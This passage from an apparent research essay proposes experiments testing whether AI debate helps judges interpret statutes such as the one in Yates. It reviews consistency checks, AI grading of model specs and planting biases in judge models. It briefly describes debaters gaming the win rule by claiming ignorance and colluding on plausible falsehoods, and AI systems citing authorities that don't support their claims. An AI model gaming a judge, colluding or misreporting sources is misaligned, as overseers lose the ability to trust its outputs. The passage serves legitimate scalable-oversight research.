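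A debate experiment could use the same idea. One debater might quote the 1947 decision on headings but leave out its exception for ambiguous words. The researchers would run the debate with and without that omission and record how often the opponent exposes it. They would also check whether exposing it brings the judge back to the verdict she reached in the debate without the omission.

Planting errors tests debate on mistakes that somebody can check. Debate could expose every misleading quotation and still be useless for deciding how much weight to give a heading. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones a strong debater would choose to make.

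### Looking for answers that can't both be right

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, showed how to find mistakes without knowing the right answers. They look for related questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

In one test, GPT-3.5 made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, then decided again after their criminal records were changed. For 78 suspects, the model denied bail but granted it when the record was worse. This is a mistake even if we don't know the right decision for each suspect. Another test used a small model that predicted human rights violations. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most reversed half of its findings of no violation.

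Suttle and Lillis swapped the advocates' sides and reversed their order, which are tests of the same kind. For *Yates*, a researcher could also change the object. If a judge says that Section 1519 covers the fish because a fish is a physical object, she should say that it covers a bloody knife too, or give a reason to distinguish them. Lawyers are good at finding such reasons, so this test is less conclusive than the one about bail.

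Passing these tests doesn't show that a judge is right, because a judge who always rules for the government will be perfectly consistent. Gorbett and colleagues' check of a claim against its opposite has the same limit. Improving one kind of consistency also may not improve others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to be more consistent about opposite questions, its serious contradictions on these questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its serious inconsistencies between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

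### Rules written for AI

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's model spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and often use other AI models to grade how well those rules are followed. No court decides what these documents mean, so researchers who study the graders already have to work without an answer key.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three leading models the full OpenAI spec and asked whether particular responses complied with it. Any two models agreed about 70% of the time, and the kappa for all three was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the rules.

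The results also depended heavily on how the researchers combined the grades. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models behaved most differently from each other, a majority of graders objected to all five models' responses 9.7% of the time. When one grader's objection was enough, the figure was 49.4%.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how five open models applied 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. The researchers then told the models how to interpret the rules, using twelve strategies based on legal theories and canons of construction. This generally reduced disagreement, though some strategies worked only for certain rules. But models that all follow the same instruction may agree without having found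 a better reading.

A model's judgment about a rule can also depend on whether it sees other rules alongside it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, compared how six models judged a rule alone and as part of a set. A response that breaks any rule breaks the whole set, so the two verdicts should agree. They differed in roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules and 40–80% with 57, nearly always because the models were more lenient when they saw all the rules together. In one scenario, an AI system told a parent to try giving a ten-year-old melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the full set.

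The models' overall verdicts almost always matched the rule-by-rule findings in the same answer, so the models must have read the individual rules differently, not just added up their findings badly.

A lawyer wouldn't necessarily call this a mistake, because courts often read a provision in light of its neighbors, as Ginsburg did with "tangible object". A researcher could separate legitimate context from distraction by running a debate about Section 1519 three times: alone, with the neighboring sections on financial records, and with the same amount of text from an unrelated law. If adding the unrelated law also makes the judge favor the narrow reading, legitimate context isn't the reason.

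### Planting a bias

Researchers could train a judge to give statutory headings more weight than she previously thought they deserved, then test whether debate corrects that bias. This test would not require knowing the right weight for a heading, which nobody knows.

Suppose an ordinary AI judge chooses the narrow reading in 40% of cases, and a copy trained to prefer narrow readings chooses it in 70%. After hearing the same debates, they choose it in 45% and 55%. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 10, which suggests that debate weakened the bias, whichever readings are right. If the gap stays at 30 points, debate has failed to reduce a bias that the researchers know is there.

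The "narrow" and "broad" instructions that He and colleagues used could provide an easy first version. Without instructions, all five models leaned toward broad readings on average, but He and colleagues identified scenarios in which the two instructions led to opposite answers. However, GPT-4o upheld the same conviction under every judicial philosophy that Posner and Saran told it to adopt. An instruction doesn't always change a model's decisions, so training may be more reliable.

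The same method could test for shared blind spots. Researchers could train both debaters and the judge to overlook arguments from a statute's verbs, then replace one debater with a copy that lacks this training. If the verdicts change, the missing arguments affected them. But a bias that researchers add may be cruder than one a model picks up from millions of documents, so success on this test would be weaker evidence than failure.

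### Changing the debate

Some of these problems need a different protocol. Software can compare quotations with their sources, which would leave people to judge how much each source should count. It is harder to check whether a real case supports the claim a lawyer cites it for. Demir cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, 933 of which include a real authority that doesn't support the claim. Wrong citations fell by half when the best language model's answer was accepted only if a decision model agreed. People would still have to check the answers on which the two models disagree.

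A test could also let debaters agree, as in the 2018 proposal and in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where both models can win. If they agree about a statute, the judge could save time on an easy question, but both debaters could also have missed the same point. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both debaters for seeming honest, because the debaters could then collude on statements that sound consistent but are false.

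A third debater, Carol, could look for a reading that the question doesn't mention. In *Yates*, she might propose that "tangible object" covers a murder weapon but not a fish. Irving and colleagues considered debates with more than two debaters but noted that such games are harder to solve. Alice and Bob might also both gain by dismissing Carol's reading. One solution is to have Alice and Bob debate first and the winner debate Carol, so that each debate has two sides. Carol should have to name a case in which her reading gives a different result from both of theirs, because otherwise she could win by rephrasing one of their readings. She should also come from a different model family, or be a person, to make shared blind spots less likely.

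### Allowing "the text does not settle it"

The judge could also be allowed to find that the text doesn't settle the question. Similarly, in the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if she successfully argues that the ignorance is justified.

In their vacation example, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks no advantage of Alaska offsets. They give a more exact version for board games. Suppose a debate can last only 100 moves, and Alice says that the game will take too long to resolve. The debaters then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying only to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, the question had an answer; otherwise, Alice has justified her claim.

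Bob could defeat such a claim about the laptop full of catch records by pointing out that both readings of Section 1519 cover it. He would have much more trouble defeating the same claim about the fish, because Alice can answer each of his arguments with one that several Justices accepted.

Claiming ignorance could become a winning move in every case. Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything. In law, the debater with the weaker case has the most to gain from this move. Suppose Alice has a 5% chance of winning on the merits. If a successful claim of ignorance counts as a win, she should make it whenever the judge has more than a 5% chance of accepting it. Counting it as a tie worth half a win raises that threshold only to 10%, so the judge would still have to reject at least nine out of ten such claims in easy cases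 to remove the incentive to make them.

In a criminal case, the rule of lenity makes this worse. It resolves ambiguity in the defendant's favor, so the defendant's debater would always have a reason to argue that the text is unsettled. That may be fair to defendants, but we would learn little from a verdict of "unsettled" unless the judge regularly rejected that argument in clear cases.

Irving and colleagues point out that we would notice if debaters claimed ignorance so often that debate became useless. But we might not notice if a debater gave a confident answer when it should have admitted ignorance, and its opponent couldn't show that the confidence was unjustified. Settled questions can reveal unnecessary claims of ignorance, much as Demir's test measures unnecessary answers of "none". Questions on which lawyers split evenly are the best available test for false confidence. However,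 an even split doesn't prove that the text leaves the question open, because on Dworkin's view half of the lawyers could be wrong.

### A proposed experiment on split decisions

This proposal builds on the design of Suttle and Lillis, and its numbers are illustrative. Researchers would collect 120 US appeals decisions in which the judges split over the meaning of a statute, along with 60 settled questions, such as whether an appeal was late. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme estimate that about 13,000 split decisions since 1950 meet their criteria, although many of those aren't about statutory meaning. Half of the 120 cases would have been decided after the models were trained. Lawyers would write the case summaries from the parties' briefs, not the court's opinion, so that the summaries don't reveal the outcome.

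The debaters would be two strong AI models and two weaker ones, each from a different company. Practicing lawyers and AI models weaker than all four would judge. Each case would go through five conditions:

1. The judge reads the statute and the facts alone.
2. One consultant argues for the reading it prefers.
3. Two debaters make one statement each.
4. Two debaters argue for three rounds, and software checks their quotations.
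5. The debaters do the same, but the judge may also find that the text doesn't settle the question.

In the last three conditions, the researchers would run each debate three more times, once with the debaters' sides swapped, once with the order reversed, and once with nothing changed. The unchanged repeat would show how often verdicts change by chance. AI judges could hear every version, but each lawyer would hear a case only once, because they would remember it the next time.

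| Test | Result that favors transfer | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a strong and a weak debater | Verdicts change about as often as in an unchanged repeat | The strong debater usually wins from either side |
| Give the same judge different pairs of debaters | Strong pairs lead to the same verdict more often than weak pairs do | Strong pairs agree no more often |
| Plant a misleading omission | The opponent exposes it and the verdict recovers | It works as often as in consultancy |
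| Train a judge to prefer narrow readings | The gap from an ordinary judge shrinks | The gap stays the same or grows |
| Ask settled questions | The judge is right and rarely says "unsettled" | "Unsettled" often wins |

If an unchanged repeat altered 10% of verdicts and swapping the debaters altered 25%, researchers would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference with 120 cases. Before they start, they should decide how large a difference would count against transfer.

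This experiment comes closest to testing the theory when it compares different pairs of debaters. Better debaters should lead a judge to her considered verdict more consistently. The researchers should also ask for her opinion after every statement, as Irving and colleagues suggest. If each new statement is still changing her mind when the debate ends, the debate hasn't converged.

A stubborn judge could ignore the debaters and still do well on several of these tests, but she would fail the test with the trained bias because her copy would be just as stubborn in preferring narrow readings. Strong pairs might also agree because they miss the same arguments. To check for this, the researchers would search the court's majority and dissenting opinions after each debate for arguments that neither debater raised. They would then show these to the judge and record how often her verdict changed.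 In *Yates*, for example, if the debaters overlooked the statute's verbs, the researchers would show the judge Justice Alito's point about them.

The researchers would record how often verdicts match the court's majority but wouldn't treat that rate as evidence for or against transfer. The results could also be mixed. Debaters might expose nearly every misleading quotation, while the judge trained to prefer narrow readings still preferred them. That would support using debate to check what the sources say, but not to decide how much weight to give them.
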